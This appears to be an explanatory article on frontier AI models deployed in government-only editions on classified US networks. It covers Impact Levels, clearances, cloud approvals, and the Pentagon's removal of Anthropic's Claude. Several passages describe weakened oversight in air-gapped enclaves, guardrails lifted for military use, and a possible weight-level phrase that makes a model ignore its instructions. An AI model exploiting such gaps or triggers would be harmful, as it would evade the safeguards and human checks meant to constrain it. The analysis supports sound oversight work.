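# Government-only editions of frontier AI models on classified US networks

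## Classified networks, isolated clouds and commercial AI models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best-known American ones are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most people use them over the internet, but since 2024 US defence and intelligence agencies have also run such models on classified networks, which hold government secrets and have no open connection to the internet. Some are government editions, versions of a commercial model, or of the product around it, that a company offers only to government customers. According to public accounts, Claude was the first large language model used in classified systems. The Scientific American article *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* dates its arrival to late 2024, on a platform belonging to the defence contractor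 Palantir.

When an intelligence analyst uses an AI model on a Top Secret network, nobody outside the analyst's agency may be able to find out what the analyst asked or whether the answer was wrong. Suppose the analyst asks the model to pick out the likely members of a smuggling ring from a thousand intercepted messages, and it gets one name wrong. On the public service, the company that made the model handles the prompt itself and could, in principle, look at the exchange, but on the classified network it may have no way to do so. The outsiders who usually catch a technology company's failures, such as customers who complain, reporters and academic testers, have no access to the classified network.

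The Wall Street Journal reported that the American commandos who seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 had used Claude through Palantir, a contractor. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the company's model had been used in the raid, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes that it meant to signal disapproval. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later heard a suit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) noted a Pentagon official's statement that an Anthropic executive had questioned the operation to a software vendor, but the court found nothing in the administrative record to show what the executive's concern was.

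### Classification, clearances and the air gap

The US government classifies information by how much harm its disclosure would do. DW lists the three main levels as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials mark information Secret if they expect its release to cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". They also place some material, much of it Top Secret, in compartments, each with its own list of people who may read it.

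A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may hold information up to a given level. To read particular information at that level, the person must also have a need to know, which means that an official in charge of the information agrees that their work requires it. A Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle an Army logistics officer to see a CIA analyst's prompts. Need to know can be the harder barrier for anyone who wants to check on a classified system, because an official can decide that a person with a clearance has no reason to look.

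Companies also need clearances. According to the District Court, the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company received its Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a firm support classified projects.

Classified networks are separated from the internet by what people call an air gap. These networks can be large. SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information, connects military organisations across the world. Officials and vendors use "air-gapped" loosely to mean that data and software cross between the network and the internet only by controlled transfer. Someone carries files over on inspected media, or passes them through a device that filters what may cross. A software product that normally reports its errors and usage to its maker over the internet can't do so from such a network.

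### The Impact Levels, and what "IL7" means

Commercial clouds complicate this because they put the Pentagon's data on machines that a private company runs. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages much of the Pentagon's information technology, therefore rates cloud services on a scale of Impact Levels. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines each level by how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if somebody leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable.

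| Level | What the cloud may hold | Who shares it | How users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data and low-sensitivity unclassified data | Anyone, including the general public | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which agencies must protect although it is not secret | Mainly US federal, state, local and tribal governments and their contractors | For most Pentagon users, the unclassified military network |
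| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors working on Secret systems | Private links to SIPRNet, or other approved circuits |

The numbering has gaps because DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) merged levels 1 and 3 of an earlier six-level scheme into levels 2 and 4 without renumbering the rest.

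GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, operates at IL5, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used this unclassified system by May 2026, so it accounts for a good deal of military AI use. By contrast, DISA requires an IL6 cloud to run entirely on dedicated infrastructure, kept apart from the operator's other infrastructure. Only companies under contract to a federal department may supply one, and DISA still expects it to be "an exact or close copy" of the company's commercial cloud. DISA's companion *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), written for the government's side of the arrangement, adds that an IL6 cloud must either stand alone or connect to Secret networks.

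The table stops at IL6 because DISA's scale ends there. Yet in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments". The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (the Pentagon has called itself the War Department since September 2025), does not define IL7, and neither does the January 2025 edition of DISA's guide. Missions above Secret are outside the guide's scope, and DISA refers readers who need a cloud at those levels to the intelligence community's own services. DISA removed a section headed "Beyond Level 6" while finishing the guide's second release in March 2016, "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016).

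The available explanations of IL7 come from the trade press. Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026), calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". DefenseScoop describes it as the level for clouds that handle Top Secret and other highly sensitive information. IL7 is most likely shorthand for Top Secret clouds, perhaps including compartmented ones, but this reading rests on reporters' explanations and on the number following six. IL7 is not a published standard that a company can meet and an outsider can look up. For Secret clouds, more than a hundred pages of public rules cover who may administer the machines, where the machines may be located and how the operator must report an incident. DISA's guide has nothing comparable for the level above, where the analyst in the example works.

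### National security systems

The Pentagon sorts clouds by Impact Level, while the law applies the label "national security system" to a computer system as a whole. Under the definition that NIST, the government's standards institute, reproduces, a system qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, cryptology related to national security, command and control of military forces, equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon, or anything else "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". That last category excludes payroll, logistics and similar office applications. A system also qualifies if agencies must protect it at all times because it holds classified information.

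AI on classified networks falls within the definition mainly because of its second part, which covers classified information. Even a chatbot that only tidies up briefing slides is part of a national security system if it runs on a Secret network. The statute on how agencies manage information technology, *40 U.S.C. § 11103*, reproduced by OpenJurist, uses a narrower definition. It covers only systems that the federal government itself operates and lists their purposes, with no separate part for classified information.

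The label matters because many of the rules that govern technology in civilian agencies exempt national security systems. FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for checking the security of cloud services, has baselines that do not cover them. The Committee on National Security Systems is responsible for the requirements for those systems instead.

### Four parties and one prompt

Supplying a model to an agency can involve at least three kinds of company. The provider trains the model, the cloud operator manages the hardware and platform it runs on, and the integrator builds it into software the agency can use. One company can fill two of these roles. Google, for example, trains Gemini and also runs a cloud. The eight companies in the May 2026 announcement have different roles. OpenAI is a provider, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described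 Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as "infrastructure companies". The list also includes Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. If anyone may download a model's weights, an agency with a copy may need nothing further from the company that trained it.

Palantir is the clearest example of an integrator. Its Maven software, which the military uses in operations, once included Claude. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, and that users had since tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). An integrator can therefore change the model while keeping its own software in place. Analysts may also deal day to day with a company that did not train the model and lacks the developer's inside knowledge of why it behaves as it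 does.

On the public service, a user types a prompt into a website or app, which sends it over the internet to servers that the provider runs or rents. Software there may check the prompt for signs of misuse before or while the model answers. The provider commonly keeps a record for some period, under terms that differ between products. If something goes wrong, the provider can look at the record, a court can order the provider to produce it, and the user can post a screenshot.

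In a classified enclave (a cloud region or network open only to cleared users), the same prompt takes a shorter route. The analyst signs in at a workstation on the classified network and types into the integrator's software. The software may add its own instructions or documents from the agency's files before it sends the text to a copy of the model on the cloud operator's machines. The answer returns by the same route. Any record of the exchange stays inside the enclave unless an authorized person takes it out, and an analyst who posted a screenshot would risk prosecution.

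For clouds up to Secret, DISA expects the cloud operator, the officials who run the particular system, or the cybersecurity team that watches its connections to detect trouble. The operator's staff should not be able to browse what agencies store, because DISA wants systems to be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the Pentagon controls. This encryption covers only data at rest, and a model ordinarily needs readable text while it computes an answer. If a cloud application cannot support agency-held keys, an official may accept the risk and go ahead. When one firm's software runs in a second firm's cloud inside a third firm's data centre, DISA applies the relevant requirements to all three.

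The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in putting models on Pentagon systems ends when it supplies the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. The evidence came from Anthropic, but the Pentagon was arguing at the time that Anthropic posed a security risk, so it had a strong reason to produce contrary evidence, and it produced none. The finding covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of OpenAI, Google or xAI.

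Tentatively, some cleared employees of the integrator and the cloud operator might know about the analyst's prompt, but the company best placed to recognise a fault in the model probably would not. It is much less clear whether anyone who answers to the public could find out. Inspectors general, congressional committees and judges all have some claim to look, but they would first need a reason to ask.

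### Three layers of protection on a commercial model

What the provider loses by dropping out depends on what it was doing before. In its August 2026 order, the District Court identified three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude and found that some of them also exist on Claude Gov, Anthropic's edition for national security customers. The list is based on Anthropic's account of its own product. Other providers divide the work differently, but the same three categories apply to them.

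Anthropic trains Claude with alignment techniques to make it follow human values and intentions more reliably. The effects of this training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, so they remain when the weights are copied to an air-gapped network. A provider can also train a government edition to behave differently before delivering it. Training is fallible, however. The court observed that language models can produce responses that diverge from their makers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

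The next layer is a set of real-time safeguards, which many people in the industry call the safety stack. This software runs alongside the model, detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervenes. It is separate from the weights, so a copy of the model does not include it. People have to install it in the enclave, decide what it may block, and read its reports.

The last layer is the usage policy, a contract in which customers agree not to use Claude for certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The contract can still apply on an air-gapped network, but the court found that on the Pentagon's systems the policy is a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The analyst's agency may not be the party that agreed to it, since the court's order refers to a policy that the Pentagon's "platform partners",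 which are intermediary companies, accepted.

On the public service, these layers support each other. If the model's training fails and it helps with something it should have refused, the safeguards may catch the exchange. Their alerts can also show the provider that a customer is breaking the usage policy, and the provider can then close the account. If those alerts can't reach the provider, the usage policy depends on the customer's good faith, even if the contract is still fully in force. A government edition could therefore keep some form of all three layers and still protect much less than the commercial model does. The open questions are which layers still work after the move into an enclave and who, if anyone, is warned when one fails.

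## The government editions and the networks they run on

Most of the AI products that American companies sell under government names run on unclassified clouds, so an analyst on a Top Secret network cannot use them there. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have introduced six such names since January 2025: Claude Gov, ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI for Government, ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government. Only Anthropic reserves its edition for people who work in classified environments. The Pentagon offers ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government to its entire staff through GenAI.mil, where users may not enter classified information.

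OpenAI launched ChatGPT Mil in August 2026, but that launch did not put ChatGPT on secret networks. OpenAI had signed a separate deal six months earlier to put its models on those networks, and it gave the classified version no product name when it announced the deal. Much the same is true of Google and xAI. A "government" label therefore indicates who may buy a product, but not reliably where it runs.

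### What the six names cover

Claude Gov is the clearest case of a government edition that is a different model from the commercial one. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes a custom set of models that Anthropic built using feedback from government customers. Anthropic says they understand intelligence and defence documents better than the ordinary Claude, handle more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, interpret cybersecurity data better, and refuse less often when given classified material. It doesn't explain how it made these changes. It probably further trained a commercial Claude model, since building a separate one from scratch for a small group of customers would be expensive, but that is a guess.

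Anthropic is vaguer about where Claude Gov runs. It wrote in June 2025 that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models, but this describes the customers, not the security level. An anonymous person familiar with the product said that Claude Gov can operate in Top Secret environments, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic also doesn't name a host. Amazon is the most likely one, because government customers could already get two older models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Web Services (AWS).

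OpenAI has used three overlapping names for its government editions. The oldest is ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025. An agency installs it in its own Microsoft Azure cloud and gets GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's flagship public model. The parts made for government are a workspace where staff can share conversations and files, and a console for the agency's IT managers. *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) listed IL5 among the security standards that agencies would find easier to manage if they hosted the software themselves, which is a weaker claim than saying the product had an IL5 authorization. OpenAI was still "evaluating" whether to extend ChatGPT Gov to Azure's classified regions.

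OpenAI for Government is an umbrella name rather than a product. OpenAI (2025) introduced it that June to cover its existing government work, including ChatGPT Gov and the ordinary business version, ChatGPT Enterprise. The company also offered "custom models for national security" on a limited basis, without saying what was custom about them or which agencies had any. A reader who knows only that an agency uses OpenAI for Government can infer almost nothing about the model or the network.

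ChatGPT Mil is the version on GenAI.mil. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised "a custom version of ChatGPT" for the Pentagon's unclassified work, running in an authorized government cloud whose operator it did not name. OpenAI does not specify whether "custom" refers to the model's weights or only to the product around them. The Pentagon's description suggests only the product, since it told staff to expect "a familiar commercial experience" with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up for a particular task. OpenAI says that the Pentagon's data stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. Joe Larson, who runs OpenAI's government business, told Fortune (2026) that the product would make "unclassified work throughout the Department more efficient".

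Google's product began as an offer to civilian agencies. *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) announced it in partnership with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. Google Cloud (2025) describes a platform that combines the company's AI models and agent software with its commercial cloud, which already had IL5 authorization. This suggests that the platform runs the ordinary Gemini models in an approved environment. That environment is not especially isolated, since Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against Google Search, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), and a model behind an air gap could not do that. Google Cloud has separately announced plans with the chipmaker NVIDIA to bring Gemini to "fully air-gapped environments".

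xAI launched Grok for Government in July 2025 as a bundle. xAI offered agencies its commercial tools, promised custom models for "specific customers" in national security and science, and said that its models would "soon" be available in classified environments. It later described the systems that it was preparing for GenAI.mil as xAI's "Frontier AI systems specially designed" for military and national security users, which still leaves open whether it retrained anything. The plan for GenAI.mil also included live information from X, the social network, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. By the time Grok reached the platform, the supplier's name had changed. The Department of War credits the product to Starshield AI, after the brand that SpaceX uses for government work. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in the meantime.

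| Product | Different model, or the public one elsewhere? | Host | Highest level publicly claimed | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Different: custom models | Anthropic names none; probably AWS | Top Secret, from an anonymous source in Washington Technology | In use by June 2025 |
| ChatGPT Gov | Public model (GPT-4o at launch) | The agency itself, on Microsoft Azure | Unclassified; OpenAI mentions IL5 as a standard agencies could meet | January 2025 |
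| OpenAI for Government | Both: an umbrella for several products | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | June 2025 |
| ChatGPT Mil | "Custom version" of ChatGPT; unclear whether the weights differ | An unnamed government cloud | IL5, according to the Department of War | August 31, 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | Apparently the public models | Google's commercial cloud | IL5, according to Google Cloud | August 2025; on GenAI.mil from December 9, 2025 |
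| Grok for Government | Commercial Grok, with custom models for some customers | Unclear; Starshield AI supplies it on GenAI.mil | IL5, according to the Department of War | July 2025; on GenAI.mil from August 31, 2026 |

The second column is the least certain. Of the four companies, only Anthropic plainly describes a government model with different behaviour, and that description comes from the company selling it. Two products with the same weights can also treat a request differently if their safeguards differ. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. All of that work was unclassified at the time. So a soldier asking ChatGPT Mil about explosives might get a different answer than a member of the public would,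 even if the underlying model were identical.

### GenAI.mil, the unclassified staff platform

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Gemini for Government as the first model. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Claude was never added because the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract limits, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026, so the Pentagon's "multi-model" platform ran only Google's models for almost nine months. The Pentagon had aimed to have Grok running early in 2026. Work on the ChatGPT version started in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

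People use it mostly for office work. The Department of War mentions planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with the project at OpenAI gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. A Pentagon official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". These tasks are very different from picking targets or reading intercepts, though they matter in an organisation of three million people, and controlled unclassified information can be sensitive.

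The Pentagon's headline figure is the number of people who have used the platform at least once. It passed one million after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It stood at 1.3 million at the start of May and reached 1.7 million, more than half of the workforce, by the end of August. Growth slowed from about half a million new users a month at first to about a hundred thousand.

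A count of unique users includes both somebody who works in the tool all day and somebody who tried it once in December, and weights them equally. Prompt figures are more informative. In May the War Department reported "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. Even if that meant 99 million, the average would be about 76 prompts per user, or fewer than four a week. Some of those users joined late, so the rate for people with access throughout could be higher. Still, the average user seems to have used the tool only occasionally. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the only evidence of success the Pentagon had offered for its use of AI was how much its employees used it (Warren, 2026).

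Some of those employees have been blunt about the limits. "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents," one official told Vincent in September 2026. An API lets other software call a model, and an agent is a model that carries out a series of steps by itself. The official also wanted the tool inside their email inbox. They paid for Claude at home, where they said they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Another official was more enthusiastic and had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

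The official's complaint about agents seems to conflict with the Pentagon's claim that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" by May. The Pentagon also runs courses on building them. The official and the Pentagon most likely mean different things by the word. The Pentagon counts any assistant that a GenAI.mil user sets up with standing instructions, whereas the official probably meant software that can open files, send messages and run code across several systems. Such software needs the connections that GenAI.mil lacked.

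### How models spread on classified networks

Classified use followed a separate path and began earlier. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had built a service around OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, in a cloud cut off from the internet, and that the agencies had yet to test and accredit it. Axios reported in 2026 that Claude was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, and that Anthropic calls itself the first frontier AI company to put its own models on such networks. Both claims are narrower than the usual story that Claude was first, and both can be true even if Microsoft had already put another company's model in an intelligence cloud.

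Claude arrived in late 2024 through Palantir, and for about a year it had little competition on the Pentagon's side. It is less clear whether OpenAI's models were running on classified networks in 2025. In June of that year, OpenAI said it was deploying models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons, both for scientific research and to "bolster national security readiness". OpenAI did not specify the networks, and much of the laboratories' work is unclassified. Five months earlier, it had publicised Los Alamos's use of ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise and a study of how scientists could safely use GPT-4o in biology laboratories. The laboratories also belong to the Energy Department, so deployments there would not have given the Pentagon a second supplier.

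The Pentagon's first big contracts with the AI companies did not change this. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which it presented as a way to speed up the adoption of advanced AI for national security (CDAO, 2025). *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that each award was worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop workflows for AI agents, but the Pentagon did not say for which missions. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a contract with the same office and the same ceiling, presumably the same award. The examples it gave were mostly administrative: health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence.

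The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million with each company, but this did not authorise the companies to run their models on a classified network. Seven months later, according to Axios, the Pentagon was using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only in unclassified settings and was still negotiating with all three companies about classified use. An official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

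Two of the companies concluded those negotiations quickly, just as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic was collapsing. Warren dates xAI's agreement on classified use to February 2026, citing a news report from February 23. OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27. It explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had earlier held back from classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It agreed to supply models only through a cloud, with its own safety software running beside them, and said it would not provide "guardrails off" versions.

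In a March 2 update, OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement and would need a new one to do so. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI was also not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Even after a company agrees to deploy a model, analysts on classified networks may wait months before they can use it.

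The same caution applies to the largest announcement. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon said it had agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. Hours later it added Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight already had contracts while others were still finalising the details. The Pentagon gave no prices or availability dates for any of the models. Its spokespeople did not answer DefenseScoop's request for more information, and it remained unclear which companies had full authorization to operate on those networks. Reflection had not publicly released an AI model at the time, which Warren pointed out when asking why the Pentagon had chosen it.

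So in May, "eight companies on classified networks" meant eight suppliers with permission to proceed. By September, Emil Michael, the under secretary, had told reporters that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". Michael had every reason to praise the replacements, so his comparison is weak evidence of their quality, but it does indicate that people were using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven by then. His quoted remarks on what Maven's users had tried do not mention Gemini.

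Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who previously advised the Pentagon on policy, called the May expansion "long overdue". Kahn's reasons, as quoted by DefenseScoop, were that much of the work on classified networks consists of printing briefing papers, filling in rigid forms and formatting talking points, and that people who can compare several models learn sooner where each goes wrong. Kahn also thought the Pentagon would need to train its users not to delegate too much to the models. This training would matter more as the models moved from formatting talking points to the kind of analysis that Maven supports.

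### Removing Claude

The Pentagon was removing its earlier supplier, Anthropic, while it brought in the new ones. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's products and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). That put the deadline at the end of August.

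In mid-March, the US military was still using Claude in its wartime operations in Iran, although the Pentagon had banned it as a security risk. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, expected it to take over a month even to start moving those operations to a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

On September 10, with the deadline already past, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say 90% of what. It could be a share of software systems, users or computing work. The remaining tenth could have been a set of little-used tools, in which case the transition was nearly finished, or it could have been the hardest part, with Claude built deep into other companies' software, and might have taken as long as everything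 before it. Maven, the best-known use, had already moved by then, so it was probably not causing the delay.

The Pentagon seems to have finished removing Anthropic's tools around the start of October. The BBC reported on October 5 that it had stopped using them, in a story that Prensa Libre ran in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same story, adds that the Pentagon missed its August target because Claude was built into so many systems. The removal took a little over seven months from the order, which helps in judging how easily the government could drop a model that turned out to be faulty. The Pentagon overran by about a month even with a public order from the president, a fixed deadline and several suppliers eager to replace Anthropic.

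Neither Michael's figure nor the BBC's report shows how the ban affects the intelligence agencies. In May, two months after the ban, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had not yet released to the public. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so either it had an exception or the ban was narrower than the announcements implied. It is unclear whether the October cut-off covered the NSA's use of Mythos, or how agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, are affected.

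In August a federal district judge in California ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. But the Pentagon had also acted under a second law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October a bipartisan group of 17 former officials urged that court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

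Civilian agencies are in a different position because the appeals court's ruling concerned military contracts. In February, Trump had directed them, too, to stop using Claude. It is unclear how many removed it, or whether any had resumed using it by early December 2026.

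## How a model is approved, installed and updated in an isolated cloud

Several offices share responsibility for approving an AI model for secret work. One agency clears the company that made it, others approve the cloud, and somebody carries the model's files across the air gap. Then an official in the organisation that wants the model accepts the risk of switching it on. The models that replaced Claude also had to go through this process, though some of their makers could reuse approvals that they or their partners already held. Most of the officials involved examine companies, computers and buildings, and few examine the output analysts will receive from the model.

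Approval for unclassified work does not always come before use on classified networks. In a statement about its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic dated its work on classified networks to June 2024, some months before Claude appeared on Palantir's platform. (The June date probably refers to Amazon's cloud for the intelligence agencies.) Claude received its main approvals for sensitive unclassified work only in June 2025. Anthropic could reach classified users before then through environments that Amazon and Palantir had already taken through the approval process.

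### Clearing the company

A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a facility clearance and explain why the company needs access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns and controls the company, looking especially for foreign influence, and makes sure its senior managers and security officer hold personal clearances. It records the result in a government database. Each classified contract also has a security specification that states what classified information the contractor may see and where the contractor may keep it.

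Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon granted it while Anthropic's limits on military use were in force, which suggests that officials did not then regard those limits as a security risk. A facility clearance assesses a company's people, ownership and premises. A company can get one without showing anyone a product, so the 18 months were not a review of Claude.

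The clearance lets a provider's staff work on classified projects, read classified documents and, if an agency allows it, discuss a prompt that went wrong. A provider that only hands over files might not need one, at least at first. The court's order gives no date for Anthropic's clearance, so it is unclear whether the company was cleared before its model was installed on a classified network.

### Approving the cloud

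Three systems of approval cover the cloud, and which of them applies depends on the information it will hold.

FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs, covers unclassified federal data. FedRAMP High is its strictest level, for systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm, such as those used in law enforcement or emergency services. The cloud operator must meet roughly 400 security requirements from NIST's catalogue, and an independent assessor tests whether it does and writes a report. The operator also maintains a security plan and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and keeps scanning for new ones after approval. Agencies considering the service can ask to read these documents, while the public mostly sees an entry in an online marketplace.

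A provisional authorization is the Pentagon's version of a FedRAMP authorization. DISA, the agency that sets the Impact Levels, takes the FedRAMP evidence, adds military requirements and approves the cloud service at a particular level, up to IL6 for Secret data. "Provisional" means that DISA has found the cloud suitable for systems at that level but has not given anyone permission to run a particular system there. It does not mean that the approval is a trial.

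On Top Secret networks, the relevant document is usually Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2008. It makes the head of each intelligence agency responsible for the security risk of that agency's systems, and lets the head delegate the decision to accept that risk to an authorizing official. It also directs agencies to use common standards and, where they can, to accept one another's assessments, a practice known as reciprocity. When a vendor advertises an "ICD 503 authorization", an official at an intelligence agency has reviewed the evidence, which normally stays inside the government, and accepted the risk.

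GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, according to the District Court. Anthropic did not have to build a government cloud. FedScoop reported that AI companies have generally entered the government market by partnering with cloud providers that already hold FedRAMP approval, and Claude's approvals most likely added it to the services available inside such a cloud. *Claude for government*, an Anthropic product page, now lists authorizations "up to FedRAMP High and IL6" for the ordinary Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds. It also lists Claude Gov on AWS for classified environments, a host that Anthropic's 2025 announcement did not specify.

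These approvals are useful because an assessor should notice faults that could expose the analyst's intercepts to a foreign spy, such as shared administrator passwords, unencrypted data or overdue security updates. But a model that picks the wrong man out of a thousand messages could still meet every requirement, because none of them covers the quality of its answers. The requirements are also the same whether the model translates a radio manual or compiles files on Americans.

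Patching requirements fit model weights especially badly. FedRAMP has traditionally given operators about 30 days to fix their most serious vulnerabilities, which works for the server software around the model. If the fault is in the weights, such as a phrase that reliably makes the model ignore its instructions, nobody can issue the usual small patch. The operator can filter the phrase or wait for a new model.

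So security approval should not reassure anyone about the model's behaviour. But cloud providers and the Pentagon may still check behaviour, since the District Court found that they separately evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use.

### Carrying the weights across

A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. To move software onto a classified network, staff on the unclassified side usually scan the files for malicious code and compute a hash, a short fingerprint of each file's contents. They then send the files through a one-way transfer device or carry them over on approved drives. Staff on the classified side compute the hash again to check that the files didn't change in transit. A transfer officer approves the move, and the network's owner keeps a log of who moved what and when.

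Scanning matters because some model file formats can include executable code as well as numbers. A matching hash proves that nobody altered the weights in transit, but they could have contained a hidden flaw from the start, and no scanner can determine a model's behaviour from its weights. The Pentagon conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, which helped Anthropic but offers little reassurance about the other models.

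The District Court does not describe how Anthropic physically hands over a model. Once the contractor or cloud operator has the files, it installs them on machines with suitable chips and adds the software that feeds the model prompts and returns its answers.

### Who holds the weights, the logs and the keys

The table compares four of the designs that operators offer for hosting model weights, based on the operators' public descriptions. Details inside a classified region may differ.

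| Design | Who holds the weights | Who holds the logs of prompts | Who holds the administrator accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret and Top Secret regions | Amazon, if the model runs as an Amazon service; the integrator, if it hosts the model itself | The agency or integrator, in its own cloud account | Amazon's cleared staff for the platform; the agency or integrator for its own account |
| Azure Government Secret and Top Secret | Microsoft, for OpenAI models that it offers as an Azure service | The agency or integrator, in its own subscription | Microsoft's cleared staff for the platform; the agency or integrator for its own subscription |
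| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Whoever operates the racks, subject to Google's technical protections | The agency and the operator, on site | Google, a contractor or the agency, depending on who operates the racks |
| Weights on the customer's own machines | The agency or its contractor | The agency or its contractor | The agency or its contractor |

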